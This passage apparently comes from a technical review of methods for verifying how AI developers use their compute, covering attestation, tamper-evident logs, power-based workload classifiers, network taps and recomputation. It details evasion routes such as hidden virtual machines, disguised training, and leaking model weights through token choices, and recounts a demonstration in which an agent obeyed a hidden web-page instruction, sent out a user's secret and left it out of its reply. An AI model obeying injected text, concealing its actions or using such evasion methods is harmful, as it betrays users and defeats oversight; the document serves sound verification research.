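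| Secure memory | The chip keeps all its certificates in memory and proves that it has not lost power since the verifier last checked. |
| Compute accounting | Every certificate states the GPU-hours used, and the total must match what the cluster could have done. |
| Offline licensing | The chip limits its own functions unless the verifier confirms that it has received the latest certificates. |

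The developer might also connect chips that run the approved software to others that don't. The unapproved chips could then exchange data without logging it, or an unapproved CPU could send unlogged instructions to an approved GPU. To prevent this, each chip could require a certificate from every other chip before working with it. Alternatively, the cluster's main CPU could list all the chips involved, so that additions and omissions would show up in the certificate.

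So far, only a limited version of workload certificates exists, as open-source software. A comprehensive version would need a reliable way to recognise weights and data that a developer has disguised, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

### Logging that the software enforces

A simpler approach is to build the logging into the program that runs the models. Gloria Z suggests an inference program that records metadata and compute use for every run and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log. The verifier would review the program once, note its hash, and use attestation to check that the developer's machines were running it. An administrator could not disable the logging without changing the hash that attestation reports.

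In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built a working system of this kind, CORDE, to protect the users of AI agents. Agents often have to send information to outside services such as search engines. CORDE holds back any data derived from a user's input until a separate log has confirmed a record of the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. They ran 723 agent tasks on an H100 in confidential mode, with and without this rule. The average task took 154.3 seconds with the rule and 153.7 without it, an increase of 0.44%, and all 13,402 outgoing requests matched a record in the log.

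Attesting to the agent software and the log does not by itself stop an operator from running two genuine copies of the log, sending the records to one and showing users the other. Both copies would pass attestation. CORDE prevents this by giving each log its own key pair and tying the agent software to a single log. It also numbers each user's records, so if the log signs a statement that the latest record is number 40, the user can check that records 1 to 40 are all there.

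A developer could apply the same design to internal use by blocking every job until the log has confirmed an entry for it. Capacity should not be a problem, since CORDE's log accepted about 877 records a second, enough for each of the 10,000 chips to add one every 12 seconds. Losing records is a more serious concern. If the log crashes badly enough, its replacement starts with a new key and the old records may be lost permanently. Users would notice the failure but could not tell whether it was an accident or a cover-up. Shiina and colleagues assume that a company will avoid failures that damage its customers' trust. A verifier would be safer keeping its own copy of the records.

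### What private chatbots have shown

Several companies already use attestation in AI services that they market as private. Gloria Z describes services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that run AI models in confidential virtual machines, and NVIDIA reports that its GPUs will help expand Apple's service, Private Cloud Compute. Before the user's app sends a prompt, it requests an attestation from the server and checks it. The app then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the attested software. The check is meaningful only if the companies also publish logs of their software releases or give outsiders some way to audit the code.

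An auditor could request attestations from these servers in the same way, without seeing anyone's conversations. These services are good evidence that attestation works at commercial scale, at least for inference, and that companies will pay for it when customers care.

These services are weaker evidence about internal use. A private chatbot runs a fairly stable program that the company wants outsiders to trust, while researchers change their code all the time and want to keep it secret. A chatbot user also needs to know only about the server that handles their own prompt, so these services don't have to account for a whole data centre. And the company has little to gain from cheating. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that such commercial technology is ready only if the operator cooperates.

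### Settings and later changes

Even with flawless hardware, a measurement covers only what its designers chose to include. Gloria Z reports that an audit of WhatsApp's design by the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. Feature flags, environment variables and startup options can all change what a program does. For example, if the measurement covers the developer's inference program but not a setting that controls logging, the verifier will see the same hash whether logging is on or off.

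Hashing a model's weights presents a similar problem. A developer may convert the weights to less precise numbers while loading the model, so a hash taken before the conversion may not describe the model that runs. If the rules for hashing don't specify the order of the weights, a developer could construct two models that behave very differently but share a hash, without breaking the hash function.

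The measurement also records the software at launch, which can change afterwards. Someone who gains control of the operating system could replace a program or alter its configuration without changing the original measurement. Tinfoil's design includes a configuration file in the launch measurement. A small program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report. Operators can also remove the tools that allow later changes. NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for example, disables remote login and administrator access to the command line.

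Such restrictions suit a chatbot, but research consists largely of running new code. If an attested machine lets researchers run any script they like, its launch measurement will be identical whether they are testing a safety filter or training a new model. Locking the machine down would stop the research, and approving every script in advance would slow it badly. It is more practical to attest to a layer of software that runs beneath the researchers' code and hashes every script, dataset and set of weights as it loads. Baker and colleagues give their system software roughly this role.

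### Attested software that breaks the rule

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program follows the rule. Shiina and colleagues point out that a confidential virtual machine does not by itself restrict what its software sends over the network or writes to disk. Someone has to review the source code and then confirm that the attested program was built from it. The best way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which the reviewer compiles the source independently and gets the same hash. Many programs don't compile identically each time, so companies often rely on a trusted build service that signs the result. Developers may also refuse to show outsiders the code that makes their models fast.

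Automated tools can do part of the review. Shiina and colleagues wrote a checker that examined 41,622 low-level program statements in under eight minutes, looking for ways user data could escape without a record. But the checker does not examine some components, including vLLM, the widely used program that runs the model, so people still have to review those.

Software can also pass a review and then do something nobody wanted. In a demonstration with CORDE, a user told an agent a secret and asked it not to share it with anyone outside. Later the agent visited a web page containing a hidden instruction and sent the secret to an outside address. Its reply to the user didn't mention this. The agent was running on the software that CORDE had attested, and the leak was visible only in the log. Similarly, if a research agent launched an undeclared experiment, attestation could confirm which agent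 software was running, but the verifier would learn of the experiment only if the layer beneath the agent had recorded it.

### The virtual machine that reports nothing

Even if the measurements are complete and the attested software is sound, the developer still controls the hypervisor, which can start a second virtual machine that runs a different model and keeps no log. The two virtual machines are isolated, so the first can't detect the second. Every report the verifier receives is true, but the reports omit the second machine's work.

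Gloria Z estimates how much a developer could do with a small hidden share. The yardstick is a limit of 10²⁴ operations from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. With 1% of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaching the limit would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 1% × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

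This assumes that the chips always run at peak speed. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the run would take about 289 days. A larger hidden share shortens it in proportion:

| Hidden share | Equivalent in chips | Days to 10²⁴ operations at peak speed | Days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 116 | 289 |
| 2% | 200 | 58 | 145 |
| 6% | 600 | 19 | 48 |

The last row uses the error that Dean and Larsen project for a strengthened audit, interpreted here as percentage points. An error that large might be acceptable for checking the 20% cap, but it would be far too large for checking the developer's other promise, to declare every training run. Even the 1% share would be enough for a substantial undeclared run in less than a year.

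NVIDIA's software already makes the trick somewhat harder. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential computing software, all the GPUs on a server must be in confidential mode, and a job that uses several GPUs must assign all of them to a single confidential virtual machine. While that machine was running, a second one would have no GPUs. But the developer could shut down the first machine, give the GPUs to another for a few hours, and then restore the original. The developer could also use software that lacks the restriction.

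The verifier therefore needs evidence that the approved software was present the whole time. Baker and colleagues suggest a firmware update that makes secure boot permanent, or a counter in the chip that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. These would cover the GPU's firmware. But a GPU with genuine firmware can still serve an unapproved virtual machine, so the verifier would have to monitor the CPU's software in the same way.

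They also suggest challenging the chip at random times and requiring a quick answer. Suppose the developer diverts every chip for 1% of the time, and the verifier challenges each chip once a day. About 100 of the 10,000 daily challenges would arrive while a chip was doing hidden work and would go without a valid answer. But chips also crash, restart and wait for repairs, and the example disclosures by Dean and Larsen list 7% of compute as idle. The developer could therefore blame the missing answers on faults, unless the verifier investigated a sample of them.

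With compute accounting, the verifier doesn't have to observe the second virtual machine while it runs, because its GPU-hours would be missing from the total. This works only if the verifier can tell a busy chip from an idle one, and the H100's own counters can't establish that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that they were made for debugging and not to resist tampering. Confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools, because their readings could leak the protected data. The verifier would therefore need a measure of the chips' activity that does not depend on the software running on them.

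## Classifying workloads from chip telemetry and power draw

Power draw is the obvious signal to measure, because every operation takes energy and a verifier can clamp its own meter around the power cable without trusting anything inside the server. If the developer reports a chip as idle while it is running a heavy workload, the meter will show the discrepancy.

A meter is much worse at showing how much work a busy chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide the energy that a meter records into three parts:

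Energy = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead

The verifier sees only the total energy use. The energy needed for one operation depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, and the developer controls all of these. If the declared work could plausibly take anywhere from 70 to 100 units of energy, the developer can do it with 70 and use the other 30 for hidden work without raising suspicion.

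Researchers calculated from measurements on NVIDIA's older A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power record can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. They also found a way to hide at least 41%, which for 10,000 chips would be the work of 4,100. The 116% limit falls to about 6% under the strictest conditions they considered, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work. A verifier can therefore use power readings to check a log of GPU-hours for inconsistencies, but still needs the log.

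Workload classification means inferring what type of job a chip is running from telemetry (readings of its physical activity, such as power draw, temperature and memory use), without looking at the code or data. These readings may reveal more about the kind of work than about the amount. So far, researchers have mostly tried to distinguish training from inference.

### How training looks from outside

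Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs data through the model, as it does in inference. In the backward pass, it works out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights. For the same amount of text, training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference. The verifier can't use this ratio to identify training because it doesn't know how much text the chip processed, but it can look for the repeating pattern of the three phases.

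The forward and backward passes of training do dense arithmetic, which keeps power draw high. During the weight update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, and power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update contributed most to making training recognisable. When many chips train together, they also pause to combine their results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use published descriptions of large data centres to model this pause as a drop of about 30% in power draw, roughly once a second.

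Inference has two phases. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which is dense arithmetic much like a forward pass in training. It then generates the answer one token at a time and rereads the weights for each token, so it spends most of this phase waiting for memory. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) found that on H100s the tensor units, the circuits that multiply grids of numbers, were active 10% of the time during generation and 56% during training.

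Training also needs more memory than inference. The usual method stores about 16 bytes for every weight, including the optimizer's running averages, while inference commonly needs two. A model with 8 billion weights would take up about 128 GB in training and 16 GB in inference. But developers can reduce the chip memory that training uses for reasons other than hiding it. To save space, Yang and colleagues keep most of the data structures used in training in the host computer's memory and bring only a few layers of the model onto the chip at a time. For a model with 14 billion weights, those layers take up less than 6 GB.

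No single telemetry reading can establish whether a chip is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) compared the number of operations per byte of memory traffic across 286 set-ups that involved no training. About 35% fell within the range typical of training, and processing prompts sometimes produced almost exactly the same ratio as training. A classifier therefore has to use patterns over time.

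### Readings built into the chip

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a GPU's ordinary built-in readings could classify its workload. NVIDIA's management software reports nine they could use: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host. They collected these once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the chip.

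Profiling tools give much finer detail but slow the workload prohibitively. According to Rahman and Tajdari, an earlier system called WAVE, which relies on such a tool, adds 1,200–5,300% to running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours.

They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised as something else), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. For each 30-second stretch of readings, they calculated 166 statistics, including how regularly the power draw repeated. They fed these to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

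The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the stretches that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that didn't. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data, it still correctly identified at least 99% of the undisguised work on that model.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to see through them. Once it had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A real verifier can't count on having seen the developer's disguise before, so the more useful test leaves one family of disguises out of the classifier's training data and then measures how often the classifier detects it:

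| Disguises left out of the training data | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Average of the 18 families devised without inside knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| Families that spread training over several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Hardest family devised without inside knowledge | 59.1% |
| Hardest family of all | 42.6% |

In the hardest case, the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and hid small changes to the weights among a large amount of inference. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a disaster scenario, in which the developer has stolen the verifier's classifier. But they have released theirs publicly, so every developer would have the same advantage over a verifier that used it unchanged. The verifier would do better to train a private version.

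The high scores for several GPUs are encouraging because serious training runs need many chips. Chips that train together must exchange data in a recognisable pattern, which the developer would also have to disguise. A second meter can help too. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's readings on a desktop computer with those of a smart plug at the wall. Some disguises made the CPU work hard, and the plug detected this when the GPU's readings did not.

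All of these results assume that the developer can't use its control of the host's software to forge the readings.

### A probe that belongs to the verifier

Gargiulo and Kulp bypassed that software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. The probe supplies only one signal, but they sampled it about 10 million times a second. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings. These covered 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion weights, doing inference and three forms of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so a verifier could probably use much slower equipment.

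They added 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The ranges in this table reflect uncertainty across the 17 models:

| Type of disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by a classifier that had seen the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
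| Mixing very small updates with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra test for the update's power dip | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The hardest disguise resembles the one that reduced Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 42.6%. The extra test works because the faster probe can pick out a single update, even one that takes up only about 1% of the recording.

The disguises reduced the developer's training speed by 28% to 69%, so it would need about 140 to 325 chips to match the output of 100 chips training openly. That would make hidden training more expensive and leave more missing GPU-hours that compute accounting could detect.

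However, Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, so their classifier was never trained or tested on generating answers, which takes up most of the time in many AI services. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later used new recordings from the same type of chip to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one trained on disguised workloads flagged every sample of prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but completely missed a training job that shared the chip with inference. A verifier could not have known in advance which of these errors to expect.

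### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson proposes a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of training or of disguises. On one H200, Kimpson recorded a small model reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle, then hid bursts of training among the inference. The detector caught all 188 bursts, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

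The detector depends on the recordings that define normal work. If they omit something the developer legitimately does, the detector may raise a false alarm whenever that work runs, which the verifier will notice. If the developer manages to include some training in the recordings, the detector can miss hidden training from then on. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and occasionally test the detector with known training. The recordings should also span several days, because a simpler version of the detector that used recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

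This approach suits a data centre that only serves a few stable models. Research is much harder to describe in advance, because people and agents constantly start new kinds of jobs. Each new kind would need its own recordings, or it would set off an alarm. An alarm shows only that the work differs from the declaration. In Kimpson's tests, non-AI jobs set off the alarm almost continuously.

### Timing a chip's answers

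*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the verifier can trust neither the host computer nor the chip's own readings. The verifier instead sends the chip puzzles and times its answers. Some puzzles occupy the processor continuously, and a chip busy with other work solves them more slowly. Another fills much of the chip's memory with random data, and the verifier requests calculations on that data at unpredictable moments. If a large model has pushed the data out to the host's memory, the answer arrives noticeably late. On an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds.

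In tests of the puzzles on an H100 and an older T4 that were also running language models, larger models generally caused longer delays. The continuous puzzles used extra power and noticeably slowed the models. The memory puzzle barely affected speed, but its 60 GB of random data would fill three-quarters of a standard H100's memory.

Monfared and colleagues did not calculate error rates, so their results can't go in the same table as the others. They also studied a different question. A late response suggests that something else is using the chip, which could help expose a chip falsely reported as idle, but it doesn't indicate whether the other job is training or inference.

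### From one server to a data centre

None of these experiments used a machine larger than an eight-GPU server, and most used a single chip. The largest model that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion weights, and they note that frontier models are often much larger. They expect training across many servers to be easier to recognise because it involves so much communication, but they didn't test this. They tested only NVIDIA hardware.

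Installing a probe on every chip would also be a large undertaking. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues ask whether one meter on a building's power supply could instead detect a large training run by its once-a-second rhythm. In simulations, their method, which needs only two readings a second, detected at least 96% of five-minute samples of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1%. One of the eight disguises they tried hid most of the samples. In small training experiments, versions of that disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

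But they had no power records from a real data centre, and they used their own model of inference. The method also detects a rhythm that isn't unique to training. Testing a model on a large batch of questions can produce a similar rhythm, and so can servers that only read prompts. Batteries that smooth the building's demand to help the electricity grid could hide the rhythm of training. And if the developer has declared some training in the same building, a single meter would pick up the declared run as well as any hidden one.

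### False alarms among 10,000 chips

An error rate of 3% sounds low, but it produces many false alarms when almost all the chips are doing what they should. Suppose that 100 of the developer's 10,000 chips are training secretly and the other 9,900 aren't training at all. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, one reading of each chip gives:

Correct flags: 100 × 98.9% ≈ 99

False flags: 9,900 × 3.06% ≈ 303

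About a quarter of the 402 flags are correct. If the developer uses the hardest disguise, the classifier flags about 43 of the secret chips along with the same 303 others, so only one flag in eight is correct.

The verifier could wait for several flags in a row before it acts. If each reading's errors were independent of the last, this would work very well against undisguised training:

| Flags required in a row | Secret chips caught, no disguise | Secret chips caught, hardest disguise | Other chips flagged |
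|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 43 | 303 |
| 2 | 98 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 97 | 8 | Fewer than 1 |

The verifier could detect disguised training better by counting flags over a longer period. Over 50 minutes, or 100 readings of 30 seconds each, an ordinary chip would collect about three flags and a chip using the disguise that is hardest to detect would collect about 43, so the verifier could easily tell them apart.

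The errors may not be independent, though. Suppose 303 chips are running a large evaluation that looks like training. The classifier will flag the same 303 chips every time, and a thousand readings will be no more informative than one. An average error rate of 3.06% could come from brief mistakes on every chip or from constant mistakes on a few. Disguises can have a similar effect. In the simulated data centre, Kimpson and colleagues combined five-minute samples over a day and caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. For the remaining runs, about one in eight, the evidence did not build up at all, so running the same test for longer would not have caught them.

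Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up across a large cluster. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate could be very different, since this estimate comes from a single alarm and the chip was idle for all but half an hour. Still, a verifier could not send someone to investigate each alarm. It would need a quick second check, such as comparing the flag with the log or re-running part of the declared job.

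### Customers, agents and reinforcement learning

All of the classifiers try to determine whether a chip is training. The developer in the example may train as much as it likes within its 20% cap, as long as it declares every run, so flagging a chip that the log already lists as training adds nothing. Classification is most useful when it flags a chip that the log lists as serving customers, because the flag contradicts the log and could expose a training run that the developer had reported as inference.

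Workload classification can't distinguish research agents from customers when both use the same model, because the chips perform the same kinds of operations for both. Power draw depends on the length of the prompts and answers and on how many requests the chip handles at once, not on who sent them. Agents may work more steadily through the night than customers do, but the developer could obscure this by mixing their requests on the same chips. None of the studies tried to tell the two apart. If 1,000 chips ran research agents and the log listed them as customer service, a perfect classifier would label all of them as inference and not detect the false entry.

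Nor can a classifier separate capabilities training from safety training, because the two may run nearly identical code.

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference in one job. Yang and colleagues measured eight such jobs and found that generating attempts took 32–71% of each step, while training on them took 19–47%. A verifier would see different activity depending on how the developer arranges this work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system in which the same chips alternate between generation and training, so a classifier should detect the training if it monitors those chips for long enough. Yang and colleagues run both on each chip at once, which raises tensor-unit activity from the 10% typical of generation to 51%, close to the level for training alone.

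Other developers give each part its own chips. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes such systems, which can extend over several clusters. The generating chips never perform a backward pass or update the weights, so a classifier would correctly label their work as inference, even though they are part of a training run. If they make up 70% of the job, 2,000 chips that are visibly training could belong to a job that occupies almost 6,700. A developer with 10,000 chips would then appear to be using 20% of them for research while actually using 67%. The finished attempts have to travel from the generating chips to the training chips, so evidence of the connection would be in the network traffic rather than the power draw.

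## Recording network traffic and re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can record network traffic without relying on anything the chips report by using network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a data-centre cable. If taps cover every cable into and out of a group of servers, the developer can't send those servers a job or collect the results without the taps recording it. The verifier can later rerun a random sample of the recorded jobs on other machines to check whether the results match, which is known as recomputation.

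*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) combines these steps into a design for rival governments that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, published to invite criticism. A regulator checking a company could probably accept a simpler design, but the basic steps would be the same.

### One request, from cable to verdict

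Suppose one of the developer's research agents asks a model to find a bug in a training script. The model runs in a pod, a self-contained group of a few hundred chips. The request and the answer both travel over the frontend network, which connects the pod to the rest of the data centre.

1. **Tap.** The tap copies a stream of bytes in which the request is mixed with file transfers, logins and other users' prompts. It does not try to tell them apart.
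2. **Hash.** The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It sends out only the hashes.
3. **Commitment.** The verifier and the developer both receive the hashes and note when they arrived. The developer checks them against its own copy of the traffic and is then committed to that record.
4. **Manifest.** The developer keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which describes what each stretch of hashes contains. One entry might identify a stretch as the answer to the agent's request.
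5. **Challenge.** Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The data goes to a small, guarded set of computers inside the developer's own building, with no other connection to the outside.
6. **Re-run.** These computers check the data against the hashes and the manifest. They then put the request through the declared model again and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They also check whether the work was allowed, which may require AI inspectors that read the text.
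7. **Verdict.** The developer, the verifier and a third party each supply some of the computers. If all of them reach the same verdict, the verifier receives it. For a clean record, it may be no more than a list of the hashes that passed.

The developer doesn't know in advance which hashes the verifier will challenge, so it needs to keep matching data for all of them. If it can't produce the data for a challenged hash, it fails the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false manifest or a faulty machine. Cankaya would investigate such cases but doesn't specify how.

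Re-running a large model in reasonable time takes fast AI chips, which the verifier may not trust either. In Cankaya's design, a simple computer that the verifier does trust gives the AI chip the input but withholds the recorded answer. Without that answer, a compromised chip can't fake a match, so it has to do the calculation.

### A tap that needs no shared trust

Prompts and answers pass through the tap unencrypted, so the developer must be sure that it sends out only hashes. The verifier must also be sure that the hashes are genuine. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but Cankaya and colleagues think such trust is hard to establish because a manufacturer can hide a flaw so well that inspectors can't rule it out.

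They instead give each side its own devices and a way to watch the other's. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. An optical splitter on the processor's outgoing fibre divides the light between two other fibres. One carries the hashes to the verifier, and the other carries an identical copy to the developer, who computes the same hashes independently and would notice any extra data. The splitter contains no electronics, so it can't be reprogrammed.

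The verifier's processor could still hide a message in the timing of the hashes. The developer therefore adds a device that forwards the hashes at regular intervals, and a second splitter lets the verifier's processor confirm that this device hasn't altered them.

The developer could try to smuggle data past the tap by encoding results in packet header fields that the sender can fill in freely. The design overwrites these fields with random numbers. Whichever side chose these numbers alone could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together using a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can change its number after learning the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one side chose at random.

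A hash protects the developer's data only if the verifier can't guess what went into it. A language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each hash, which makes guessing impractical.

The developer also has to store the traffic. For 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed, the calculated upper limit is 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. At the same cost per chip, the developer with 10,000 chips would pay about €2.3 million.

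The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software that handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect hardware to reach that speed, since stock exchanges and military networks already use fast taps.

### How many records to check

Re-running everything would take about as much compute as the developer has. A random sample is enough to detect cheating above a certain rate:

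P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of records that are false, n is the number checked, and P is the probability of finding at least one false record. If 1% of records are false, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the verifier has a 95.1% chance of catching the developer.

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% rate of false records | Chance of catching a 0.1% rate |
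|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of records. If 10,000 out of 1 million records are false, a random check has a 1% chance of finding a false one. If the fleet grows a hundredfold and the developer still falsifies 1% of its records, the chance is the same, and 300 checks are still enough.

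However, 1% of a larger fleet is more compute. A hidden job on 100 chips is 1% of the work of 10,000 chips but only 0.01% of the work of a million. The verifier would need about 30,000 checks to catch it in the larger fleet with the same probability.

The verifier also has to sample records in proportion to the compute they represent. A training run that occupies 100 chips for months may produce only a handful of records, and a sample that weighted every record equally would almost never include them among millions of short customer requests.

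The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If 1% of records are false and checks detect only half of those they examine, the chance that 300 checks will catch at least one falls from 95% to 78%.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Recomputation works best if an honest re-run always matches the original, but AI models don't always give the same output for the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always chose the token to which it assigned the highest probability.

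The cause is rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a chip that keeps three digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

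On a real chip, the order of operations depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests that the chip processes together. The batch size changes as requests arrive. Usually only the last digits of the result differ. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

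### Accepting near matches

Karvonen and colleagues' method tests whether any differences are larger than rounding would explain. A model normally picks each token partly at random, by giving every possible token a score, adding a random number to each score, and taking the token with the highest total. If the developer and the verifier use the same seed, the value from which a computer generates its random numbers, both will add the same numbers.

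The verifier feeds the whole recorded answer through the model in one pass, which is several times faster than generating it, and calculates for each token:

Gap = highest total − total for the token the developer recorded

If the verifier's model would have picked the same token, the gap is zero. A few small gaps are normal, but many gaps or large ones suggest that the developer ran a different model or changed its settings.

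In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then simulated cheating by using a compressed copy of the model that stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The method distinguished the copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Some subtler changes took 1,000–5,000 tokens to detect.

The developer can also record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for each token. With these fingerprints, the verifier needed only two tokens to detect the compressed copy. But a fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text, and the developer could have produced the text another way.

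The test was less sensitive when the two sides used different hardware. For one model, the differences between honest runs on A100 and H200 chips were large enough to hide a slight increase in how randomly the model chose its words.

Any tolerance for mismatches also lets the developer hide data in its choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get past a check of this kind. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, 10,000 chips could leak 2 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 46 days. This is a worst case, in which every chip serves requests at full speed and the developer controls every answer.

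### Matching every digit

The tolerance may be unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, repeated the same inference jobs on NVIDIA chips and got identical results, down to the last digit, as long as five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the model was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size

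Different chips of the same type gave the same results, and the content of the other requests in a batch made no difference. The exception was some software for compressed models, which adds partial sums in whatever order they arrive.

Only one of the five, the batch size, changes while a model is running, so the developer would have to log one extra number per step. Karvonen and colleagues expect approximate checks to remain necessary because real services mix hardware and software. That is a good reason for caution when customers check a provider they know little about, but a weaker one when a developer is obliged to log these details.

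The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates an NVIDIA GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. In one test on part of a small language model, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values with no mismatches. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also exactly reproduced NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications on a CPU, including those used in training.

CPUs are much slower than GPUs, but the sample is small. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that three server CPUs have enough raw speed to re-run 3,200 average requests a day. Imitating a GPU takes at least ten times as much work, so the verifier would need 30 or more CPUs. If 0.1% of the records were false, re-running 3,200 requests would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

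Requiring the re-run to match the original exactly can expose undeclared requests, because batch size can affect rounding. If the developer declares a batch of 32 requests but runs 33, the last digits of the other results will often change. To make this change visible, the developer would have to commit to a hash of some internal values along with each answer. However, Cankaya found that batch size made no difference when models were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so an extra request could go unnoticed in those cases.

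The CPU program also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type. But repeated runs of several such models on GPUs matched exactly, so a verifier with the same hardware as the developer could already check them.

### Testing what is in memory

A matching re-run shows that a declared job produced the declared result, but the same chips may also have done other work, which would have needed memory.

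A memory challenge is a timed question about what a machine has stored. For example, the verifier can ask for a random piece of the weights that the developer says are loaded. A server can read its own memory in less than 0.2 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably measure this difference.

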